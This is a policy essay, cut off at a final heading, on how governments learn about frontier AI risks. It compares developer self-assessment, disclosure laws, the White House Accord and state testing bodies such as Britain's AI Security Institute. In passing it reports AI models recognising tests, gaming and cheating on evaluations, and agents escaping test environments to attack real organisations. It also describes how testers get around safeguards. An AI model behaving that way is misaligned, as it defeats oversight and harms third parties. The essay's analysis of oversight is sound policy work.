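# Government reliance on AI companies and the case for in-house state expertise in AI security

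## What governments need to know about advanced AI and who tells them

Governments learn most of what they know about the dangers of advanced AI from the companies that build it. The most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time are called frontier models, and only a handful of companies, the frontier developers, build them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. An official who wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into a power grid or make a biological weapon usually has to start from what its developer has disclosed.

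There are three competing views on what to do about this. One is that governments should rely on the developers, because they know their models best, and require them to disclose what they know. Another is that the state needs in-house capability, with its own staff, computing power, tools and access, so that it can assess a model without relying on a company's account. The third is that third-party evaluators should do the checking. These are private or non-profit organisations that are part of neither the developer nor the state.

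### Why models need testing

Nobody can work out what a frontier model can do from its design, the way an engineer can work out from a bridge's drawings how much weight it will carry. The developer chooses the structure of the network, the data and a training goal, and an automated process then adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well. Nobody can simply read the weights to see whether the model can find flaws in software or guide a novice through a laboratory protocol, so people find out by setting it tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, treats this as a limit on what anyone can claim to know. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes its statement that how models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for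 developers".

A test result holds only for one version of a model in one set-up. Developers now get much of their improvement from techniques applied after initial training, such as letting the model use more computing power before it answers, so a model that passed a test in March may be able to do more in June. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Testers therefore want earlier versions of the model, versions without safeguards, and the developer's own records, as well as the finished product.

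### What only the developer has

The developer holds the weights, which let it examine and alter the model directly. It also holds the training records, unreleased models, and logs of incidents in which a model or safeguard failed. The company therefore knows far more about its models than the government overseeing it does, a situation usually called information asymmetry.

The information gap is widest for models that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that once a model is released, users report problems, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, but none of this happens while a model is used only internally. Internal models may also have fewer restrictions. Companies keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and they can give an internal system access to their code or the ability to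 start new training runs. By contrast, American nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies must send trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing. Kwon and Casper argue that AI oversight is circular, because regulators need information that only oversight could compel companies to provide. They cite a federal bill of September 2025 that would let regulators request a company's code, data and weights, but the regulators would first have to know which company to ask. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, adds that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew that it existed.

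In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say they promptly told the US government, consulted it on what to publish, and saw no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, which may well be prudent but prevents outsiders from checking how promptly they warned the government.

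The information gap is smaller when a developer publishes its model's weights, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Anyone can then download and test the model, as the US government's testing centre did. But the company still holds the training records and incident logs.

### Five tasks

"Knowing whether a model is safe" covers several different jobs, and a government may be good at one and helpless at another.

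1. Measuring dangerous capabilities: finding out what a model could do for someone who means harm, or could do by itself, if nothing held it back.
2. Checking safeguards: finding out whether the refusals, filters and monitoring around the model would stop a determined user.
3. Learning of incidents: hearing soon enough when a model or a company's controls have failed, including failures that involve unreleased models.
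4. Verifying what happens inside the company: establishing how it uses its internal models, how well it protects the weights, and whether it keeps its own safety promises.
5. Deciding whether a risk is acceptable: judging whether development or release should go ahead, and on what terms.

Each requires a different kind of access. To measure a capability, testers want a model without its safeguards, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. To check the safeguards, they need the version that customers will get. Learning about incidents requires someone to report them and hardly any testing. Verification requires documents, interviews and perhaps an official based at the company.

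Measuring, checking, learning and verifying are factual work. The right answers may be hard to find, but competent testers in a ministry, a company or a charity should reach roughly the same ones. Deciding is political because it involves weighing benefits against harms that fall on different people, under uncertainty that testing cannot remove. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

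The two kinds of work overlap, because choosing which dangers to test for and how much evidence is enough requires a view of what matters. In 2025 several developers could not rule out, from their pre-release tests, that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. They added safeguards and released the models, settling the political question themselves while the factual one was still open. This is normal in self-assessment, where a developer runs its own tests and then decides for itself that the risk is acceptable.

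Britain separated technical advice from political decisions more clearly in November 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave their technical assessment that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these would suffice for much more capable systems. The Straits Times quotes the passage on limitations in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The decision about how to respond was the Prime Minister's, and he chose to seek an international agreement through the G20.

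### How the information arrives

Developers publish some of what governments need to know. A system card reports a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards at release. A safety framework is a published policy on which capabilities will trigger which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that issued or updated one in 2025. Promises in these frameworks to inform governments can be loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this point because the company had written only that it "may" engage governments and would "aim to" share relevant information with them.

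Governments learn more through voluntary agreements that allow pre-deployment testing, in which someone outside the company tests a model before its release. In the United States, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Heads of government also ask companies directly. On 28 November 2026, two days before he spoke publicly about the risks, Burnham talked to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research.

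Legal reporting duties are newer. Kwon and Casper compared them as they stood in January 2026:

| Law | What the developer must report | Main gap in what the overseer learns |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | A detailed report on each of the riskiest general-purpose models when it goes on the market; serious incidents throughout the model's life | For internal systems, mainly a high-level framework document; the company decides which changes are big enough for a reassessment |
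| California, SB 53 | Incidents within 15 days; quarterly summaries of internal use | Confidential risk summaries without the underlying test data; no independent verification |
| New York, RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Incidents within 72 hours; quarterly summaries of internal use; registration as a developer | The same gaps as in California, and no protection for whistleblowers |

These duties are most useful for helping governments learn of incidents. They are much less useful for verification, because an official who receives a summary still has to trust whoever wrote it.

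Governments also get information from outside testers. METR, a research institute in Berkeley, specialises in testing whether models can replicate autonomously, and Apollo Research, in London, in testing whether they deceive. How much these groups can tell a government depends on what developers let them see. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes third-party assessment of the leading companies, focuses on assessments that use non-public information.

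Governments also learn about advanced AI from employees who speak out. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts", alongside that summer's incidents with AI agents, in a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published. The coalition complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what the models could do or whether companies kept their own commitments. The coalition was arguing for binding rules, so it is not a neutral source, but its complaint matches what Kwon and Casper found in the statutes. Whistleblowers can reveal what no test would, but they are too unpredictable for a government to plan around.

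Intelligence agencies also monitor advanced AI. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said that her service tracks unprecedented leaps in capability, according to Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia jelentette veszély valós* (2026). She wanted independent evaluators to have access to AI updates before their release, so she evidently did not regard espionage as a substitute for testing.

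### The public bodies that receive it

Three public bodies recur in this debate, and only one of them has legal power over developers.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a warning from the industry. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. He recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that they told him AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. He announced the AI Safety Institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, and it took its present name in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests leading models before and after release. It has no regulatory powers and, as Marta Granados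 Hernández noted in an opinion piece for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft give it access by agreement. Such access can become a diplomatic matter, as it did when the White House sought to have American officials review new models first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) covered the demand, and *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) covered its reported reversal.

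The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It was also founded in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* noted that the new name dropped the word "safety". It was renamed again in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered that AI be renamed "super intelligence", and its official acronym is now CAISSI. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA.

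Under all three of its names, the centre has depended on companies' consent. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to serve as industry's main point of contact in government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, an unusual duty for a testing body. It works on dangers that involve classified information through a taskforce with other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Energy. A draft bill that the House Science Committee (2026) circulated in June would establish a similar centre in NIST by statute, under another name.

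The European Union, by contrast, wrote the law first. The AI Office, which the European Commission set up in January 2024 within its directorate-general for digital policy, enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider, so it does not depend on companies' goodwill. Developers' duties under the Act took effect in August 2025. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. For the first year, therefore, the office could not compel anyone to follow the rules.

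## The case for relying on the developers

The simplest response to the information gap is to leave testing to the companies and have them report what they find. President Trump and some of his advisers favour a voluntary arrangement. Others would leave the assessment to companies but legally require them to disclose their methods and results. John Bailey takes this position in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Compulsory disclosure also has support beyond conservative circles. Anthropic backed California's disclosure law, and New York and Illinois have passed similar ones.

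### Why developers might be the best testers

Besides the weights and the unreleased versions, a developer has the people who trained the model and the computers used to train it, which can also test it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes the general argument that many frontier developers have enough money and technical expertise to put safeguards in place without the government's help. The study is about protecting models from theft and misuse, but the same reasoning applies to testing. CAISI, by comparison, gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

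The developer can also test earlier, on unfinished versions during training, and change or stop the training if a result looks bad. Outside testers usually see a model only when it is nearly finished, when the company may already be using it internally. In late September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model" (quoted in Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). Supporters of self-assessment can fairly cite this as a developer holding back a product because of its own concerns. But the choice was OpenAI's, and a rival with the same concerns might have gone ahead.

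Another argument is that state testing causes delay. In June 2026, White House advisers including the venture capitalist David Sacks warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whoever ran it. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reported the warning. For Trump, who describes AI as a race with China in which there is no "second place", delay is also a strategic disadvantage. OpenAI disagreed with Sacks and called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, even though government testing could slow its own releases.

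Delay could also make people less safe. A model that can find unknown software flaws is useful to the people who have to fix them. If the state holds the model back for two months, banks and hospitals go without it, while attackers may get a similar model from another developer or download one with public weights. This is probably the best reason to worry about slow testing, though it has less force where the company can give the model to selected defenders during the tests.

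A government test might also make people more confident than they should be, since many would take "tested by the government" to mean "safe". Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent booking a flight. Older tests checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a huge mistake it made along the way. An official pass on such a test could lead customers to drop their own precautions. But company tests can miss the same mistakes, so this argument supports self-assessment only if the company's tests are better than the government's.

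Finally, companies have reasons to be careful that do not depend on a testing body. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that because so little regulation applies before release, frontier AI will for now fall largely under tort law, which lets injured people sue. BSA (2025), a software industry association, says the "duty of care" behind many such lawsuits has the advantage that it can change with the technology, because courts ask whether a company took reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, given its role, expertise and resources. A company whose model helped with an attack could also lose customers and its reputation.

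Liability works poorly for the worst harms, however. A lawsuit usually comes after the damage, and no company could pay for a pandemic. A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness also needs to know what the company did, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes developers' practices as often highly opaque. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made liability clearer. Several of the largest developers fiercely opposed it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). They may have objected more to its requirements for external audits and a "kill switch" than to liability. Still, anyone who thinks the threat of lawsuits makes government testing unnecessary should want that threat to be clear.

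### From safety framework to system card

A company's self-assessment starts with its safety framework, which sets a threshold for each capability the company considers dangerous. For example, a model might cross a threshold if it gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company might then need to filter user requests more strictly or protect the model's weights more tightly.

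The company then tests its models against these thresholds and may act even on an ambiguous result. Anthropic was one of the developers that could not rule out in 2025 that a new model would help with biological weapons, and it activated stronger protections that May. Google tightened its security after concluding that a version of Gemini was approaching the threshold for helping users carry out damaging cyberattacks.

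When a company releases a model, it publishes a system card. Officials can then see which thresholds the company believes the model has reached, and check whether the company ran the tests and added the safeguards it promised in its framework. If necessary, they can warn the operators of power grids or water systems.

Officials will find it harder to compare companies. Mitch and colleagues found that published frameworks differ notably in how developers assess capabilities, where they set thresholds and which controls they plan to use. Two companies could therefore reach different conclusions about equally capable models while both followed their own rules. Mitch and colleagues also warn that nothing guarantees a company will keep to its policy if stronger protection conflicts with commercial incentives.

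### Making disclosure compulsory

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives these promises some legal force. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group, which recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, announced amendments based on the group's recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

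*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, explains the reasoning. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify their claims. Legislators can later use that evidence to write better rules. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic similarly supported the law because it relies on disclosure and does not prescribe technical requirements, though the company would have preferred a federal law.

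SB 53 covers developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, with additional duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, the framework must cover areas including internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and incident response. Before releasing a new or modified model, a developer must also publish a transparency report, the law's equivalent of a system card. The report describes the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and summarises the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk, such as the risk of death or serious injury to 50 or more people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

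Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists four kinds:

- unauthorised tampering with a model that causes serious harm
- a catastrophic risk that materialises
- loss of control of a model that leads to injury or major property damage
- a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards.

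The law also forbids companies to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires them to maintain anonymous reporting channels.

Some of the most worrying events of 2026 may fall outside this list. In September, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. CalMatters describes the current threshold for reporting as high, because it depends largely on whether anyone has already suffered serious harm.

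New York's RAISE Act has a similar design. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to explain more. Signing is voluntary and is one way to comply with the AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a framework, assesses each of its riskiest models, and gives the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company still makes the assessment, although under the code it should generally use outside evaluators too. Companies give much of this material to the AI Office confidentially, whereas California relies more on publication.

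Deadlines and penalties also differ:

| Law | Duties apply from | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
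| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and it would be trivial for Google. The public record may matter more, because journalists, investors and opposing lawyers can cite a specific published promise that a company has broken.

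California's law could have gone further in checking what companies disclose. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a 2025 draft that would have required annual third-party audits, but only from 2030, so that the young auditing industry had time to grow. The law Newsom signed did not include this requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill. *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), from Stanford Law School, compares the final law with ten principles for governing frontier AI and finds only partial or vague agreement.

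### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator will also assess the controls. A committee of independent board members will receive reports from all of these people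 and oversee the fixes.

Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" and called the Accord "morally binding". Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains that in practice this means political and reputational pressure, because the Accord does not have the force of law and contains no penalties. The text leaves open turning the commitments into law later. The Accord has a precedent in the voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made in 2023. The National Law Review noted then that these matched what the companies were already doing and that the government would not enforce them. Some of the new commitments also repeat existing practice.

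The external auditor is the most substantial part of the Accord, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. The four commitments send the auditor's findings to the company's board but do not require the company to share them with the government. The Accord could therefore make companies safer without officials learning much more than they know now.

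The administration has since added some deadlines. On 3 December, members of its AI task force met the signatories, and the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have their board committees meet by then. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, but the Accord still provides no penalty for breaking them.

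### Self-regulation with government help

Mitch and colleagues looked for middle ground between leaving companies alone and regulating them heavily. They studied seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They then outlined four ways to get developers to protect their models, and rated each of them:

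| Model | How it works | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress makes standards mandatory for high-risk developers; officials inspect and penalise | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must meet standards to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | An industry consortium sets standards and certifies members that pass an outside audit | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
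| Self-regulation with public-private collaboration | Companies choose their own practices, with government help in some areas | Low | Low | Light |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements about security against theft, misuse and compromise, so they provide little direct evidence about who should test for dangerous capabilities. They are still useful here because, under self-regulation, a company pays for precautions that mostly benefit other people, and this problem affects testing as well as security.

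In the collaborative model, the state offers help that companies cannot easily get elsewhere. Intelligence agencies could warn developers about foreign hackers, government specialists could try to break into their systems, and officials could help vet staff for sensitive jobs. Government and developers could also write security standards together. This work might teach officials a lot about how developers operate, but only at the companies that choose to take part.

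Mitch and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will make AI companies secure enough. The companies are racing each other, so each may see security as something that slows it down, particularly if it believes its rivals are cutting corners. In the industries the researchers studied, oversight bodies had set up compliance regimes because they believed market forces alone did not produce adequate safeguards. The researchers argue that the choice between self-regulation and mandatory standards depends largely on how dangerous one expects frontier AI to be. Someone who fears a catastrophe comparable to a nuclear accident should accept the burden of mandatory standards, they argue, while someone with a more moderate view could reasonably prefer a lighter approach.

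### The homework objection

The usual objection to relying on developers is that they are judging their own work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote one of the state's new laws on AI auditors, says in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". A developer earns money by releasing a model, so it has a reason to choose easy tests, set high thresholds and read ambiguous results generously, all of which it can do without lying.

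Supporters of compulsory disclosure reply that companies write their own tests but must publish their thresholds and results, so rivals, academics and journalists can look for mistakes. In California, employees who know that a published claim is false have legal protection if they report a catastrophic risk. A regulator that wrote the tests itself would risk fixing them in law just as they became obsolete. Ziosi and her co-authors describe "trust but verify" as combining flexibility with independent accountability.

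Publication is a good answer to the charge that nobody can check a company's claims, provided that the company discloses enough, which has not always happened. It cannot help much where the company never ran the relevant test, or where checking a claim requires access to the model itself. In those cases, somebody outside the company has to be able to ask for the missing test or repeat the one that the company ran.

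Ziosi and her co-authors accept much of this. They call SB 53 a critical first step and say that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Newsom moved in the same direction in September 2026, when he asked state agencies how to require external safety evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of their safety frameworks. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that on 18 November the state published recommendations that include safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers.

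## The case for building expertise inside government

Many people think the state should be able to repeat a developer's tests and run those the developer left out. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak said in a New York Times interview that The Indian Express reprinted. "That is the job of democratic institutions." Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) urged Congress to make CAISI, the American testing centre, permanent, fund it adequately and staff it with well-paid, non-partisan experts, while keeping the tests voluntary. OpenAI also wants CAISI to have more resources. Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (October 2026) called for Washington to start rebuilding its expertise at once.

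The argument predates the institutes. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone (then at the University of Cambridge) and Jack Clark (then at Anthropic) proposed that governments measure AI continuously, as they measure inflation or road traffic. They thought governments relied too much on convening expert panels, which was slow and irregular. Facial recognition and deepfakes had caught officials off guard even though researchers had been publishing progress on the underlying technology for years.

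Whittlestone and Clark argued that doing this work in-house would produce results that better fit policymakers' needs, because the same government would set the questions and use the answers. It would also train officials who could advise other departments, and leave the government with tools it could reuse without depending on outsiders. Governments could still contract out specialised research, provided they set its objectives and kept the core datasets and tools. Whittlestone and Clark also warned that a government might set up a measurement body whose findings never reached decision-makers.

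They had a precedent in NIST, which in 2019 tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that their accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups. But they asked for much less access than government testers have today. They wanted officials to examine only what an ordinary customer could buy, so a government would have learned nothing about unreleased models.

### Reading, testing and building

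People who call for state expertise can mean very different things by it. The least ambitious version is a team that can read a company's evidence critically. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a Hoover Institution essay by Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), treats this as the minimum. The essay says it may be wasteful for public institutes to repeat expensive tests that companies do better, but an institute "must at least be able to rigorously evaluate the quality of the private work".

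A government that wants to run its own tests also needs computing power, secure systems, testing software and access to the models. AISI spent two years building its technical tools and published parts of them in June 2026, with a guide for organisations that want to build something similar.

Building models is far more ambitious. Zelikow and his co-authors, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, argue that democratic governments will need some models trained specifically to be capable of terrible harm. A hostile state could train such a model on its own military or criminal data, and no company has a commercial reason to find out what it could do. They compare this with vaccine research, in which scientists work with dangerous pathogens to counter them, and call it a "morally challenging necessity". A government's model of this kind would need extraordinary protection against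 theft because it would be close to a weapon.

Even under this plan, governments would still depend on the companies. Zelikow and colleagues see no prospect of public institutions matching the private sector's money, staff and knowledge, so they expect companies to do most of the work in partnership with the state. They leave open whether governments should own or sponsor more general systems. The usual arguments for in-house expertise support reading and testing, but only the fear of what hostile states might build supports going further.

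### What a public tester can offer

AISI has no AI model to sell, so it loses no revenue when a model does badly in testing. This is a strong argument against letting companies assess their own models, but a weaker one for giving the job to the state, because a charity has no model to sell either. Governments may also want favourable results, since they hope for investment from AI companies and often need the companies' consent to test anything. Individual officials can have conflicts of interest too. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute.

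Classified knowledge is harder to find outside government. To judge whether a model's chemistry advice would help someone make a weapon, a tester has to know which steps people usually fail at and who is currently attempting them. Zelikow and colleagues point out that companies lack the threat intelligence and other classified information that governments may have. AISI recruits partly from the intelligence agencies, and Adam Beaumont, its interim director earlier in 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A government could give private evaluators security clearances and share some secrets with them, but it would probably still keep the most sensitive ones to itself. The disadvantage of relying on classified evidence is that the public cannot check the conclusions.

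A state that has never run a test will also struggle to judge other people's. If a company reports that its model failed to complete a simulated cyberattack, the model may have been incapable of it, or the testers may have stopped it too soon. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute showed in 2026 that letting an AI agent use more computing power changes its measured capability. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Officials who have dealt with these problems know to ask what limits the company set and to read the logs. The field has not yet agreed on its methods. Once it has, a smaller team might be able to judge results from written reports.

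In a crisis, ministers may need advice within hours. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws, and AISI published its findings six days later. AISI could do this because it already had the staff, the tests and access to the model. Nobody can do a thorough evaluation in a few hours, but people who tested the previous models can quickly say whether a new claim is plausible. The developer could answer even faster, but it might also be worried about lawsuits if the emergency involved its own model. Such judgements matter because, as *The Closing Window* argues, governments need to recognise when to restrain development before companies have systems that can automate AI research. The paper also argues that existing benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

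Ministers also need an adviser who answers to the public. Zelikow and colleagues would likewise have democratic government weigh risks against benefits, informed by evaluators. A private tester answers to its board, clients or donors, whereas Parliament can question a minister about what a public institute found and what the government did about it. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint adds that a government tester would offer a clearer route from testing to enforcement. In Britain this is only a possibility for now, because AISI cannot enforce anything.

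### How a government tests a model

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the procedure in unusual detail. It dates from October 2024, so some details may have changed.

At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, companies agreed that governments should test their models before release, and AISI has since arranged access with individual developers. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. AISI cannot test everything, so it concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computing power used in training as a rough guide.

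A company may be planning to release its model within weeks, so AISI staff design the tests, decide how to score them and draft the report before the model arrives, leaving room for the results. This practice, which scientists call preregistration, gives reviewers time to find mistakes and makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis after seeing the results. AISI gives each main company and each pre-release exercise a code name, and only named staff who need the information can see it.

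The developer then supplies the model. AISI wants both the version that customers will get and a helpful-only version. It also wants to be able to switch the surrounding safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). The company's specialists explain what they know about the model and share their test results so that AISI can compare them with its own.

A model can fail a task because testers gave it poor instructions, so they try to draw out its best performance, which is called elicitation. They reword instructions, adjust settings, fine-tune the model, get around any remaining safeguards, and add software that lets it use the internet or make several attempts at a problem. They refine these methods on one set of tasks and measure performance on another to avoid overestimating what the model can do. AISI admitted in 2024 that it was far from being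 able to say it had found the most a determined user could achieve. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous.

To save time, AISI planned three levels of testing, with worrying results at one level leading to the next:

| Level | When AISI would use it | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | To look quickly for possible problems | Automated questions and tasks | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
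| Standard | When light tests suggest a significant increase in a dangerous capability | Tailored elicitation, new attacks on safeguards, some probing by experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | After a large jump in capability or a concerning result in standard tests | Full red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker, and possibly trials with human participants | Several weeks |

In a typical automated cyber test, the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, and software checks whether it succeeded. For open-ended questions, another AI model often marks the answers using an expert-written guide, and staff compare its marks with those of human experts. A light test may miss something and so never trigger the deeper one, a risk that AISI lists as an open scientific problem.

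Testers then compare the model with people. A model's result on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network is easier for a minister to interpret if they know the attack would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. To measure how much a model helps with misuse, AISI can compare people using it with people using existing tools such as internet search. The designers must decide how long participants get, whether they can go online and how to keep them motivated, and each choice can change the result.

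The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports privately to the developer, ideally before release. Xander Davies, who leads a red team there, says companies try to fix the weaknesses his team finds and then report back, and the team can then attack the improved version. AISI does not reveal its full methods, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. It also wants guarantees that companies will not log its queries. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists two purposes for this work: informing governments and helping developers strengthen their systems. These purposes are usually compatible, but a team that helped design a fix may find it harder to tell ministers that the fix is inadequate.

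AISI also shares its findings with government. It works with the national security agencies to identify and prepare for new threats, and shares some of its research only with certain agencies and companies. It has had unusually direct access to the Prime Minister. Under Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, Jade Leung was both the Prime Minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer.

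AISI publishes only some of its results. techUK (2024), a British technology trade body, explained at the start that AISI would withhold proprietary, sensitive or national security information. Since then, AISI has published assessments of individual models and, in December 2025, its first overview of trends, which drew on two years of testing. It does not certify any model as safe because it considers the science too immature.

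Running these tests can be dangerous. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it described how it had made its testing environment more secure and what work remained. A government that wants to test dangerous models must therefore also be able to contain them.

### Why a developer might want a strong public tester

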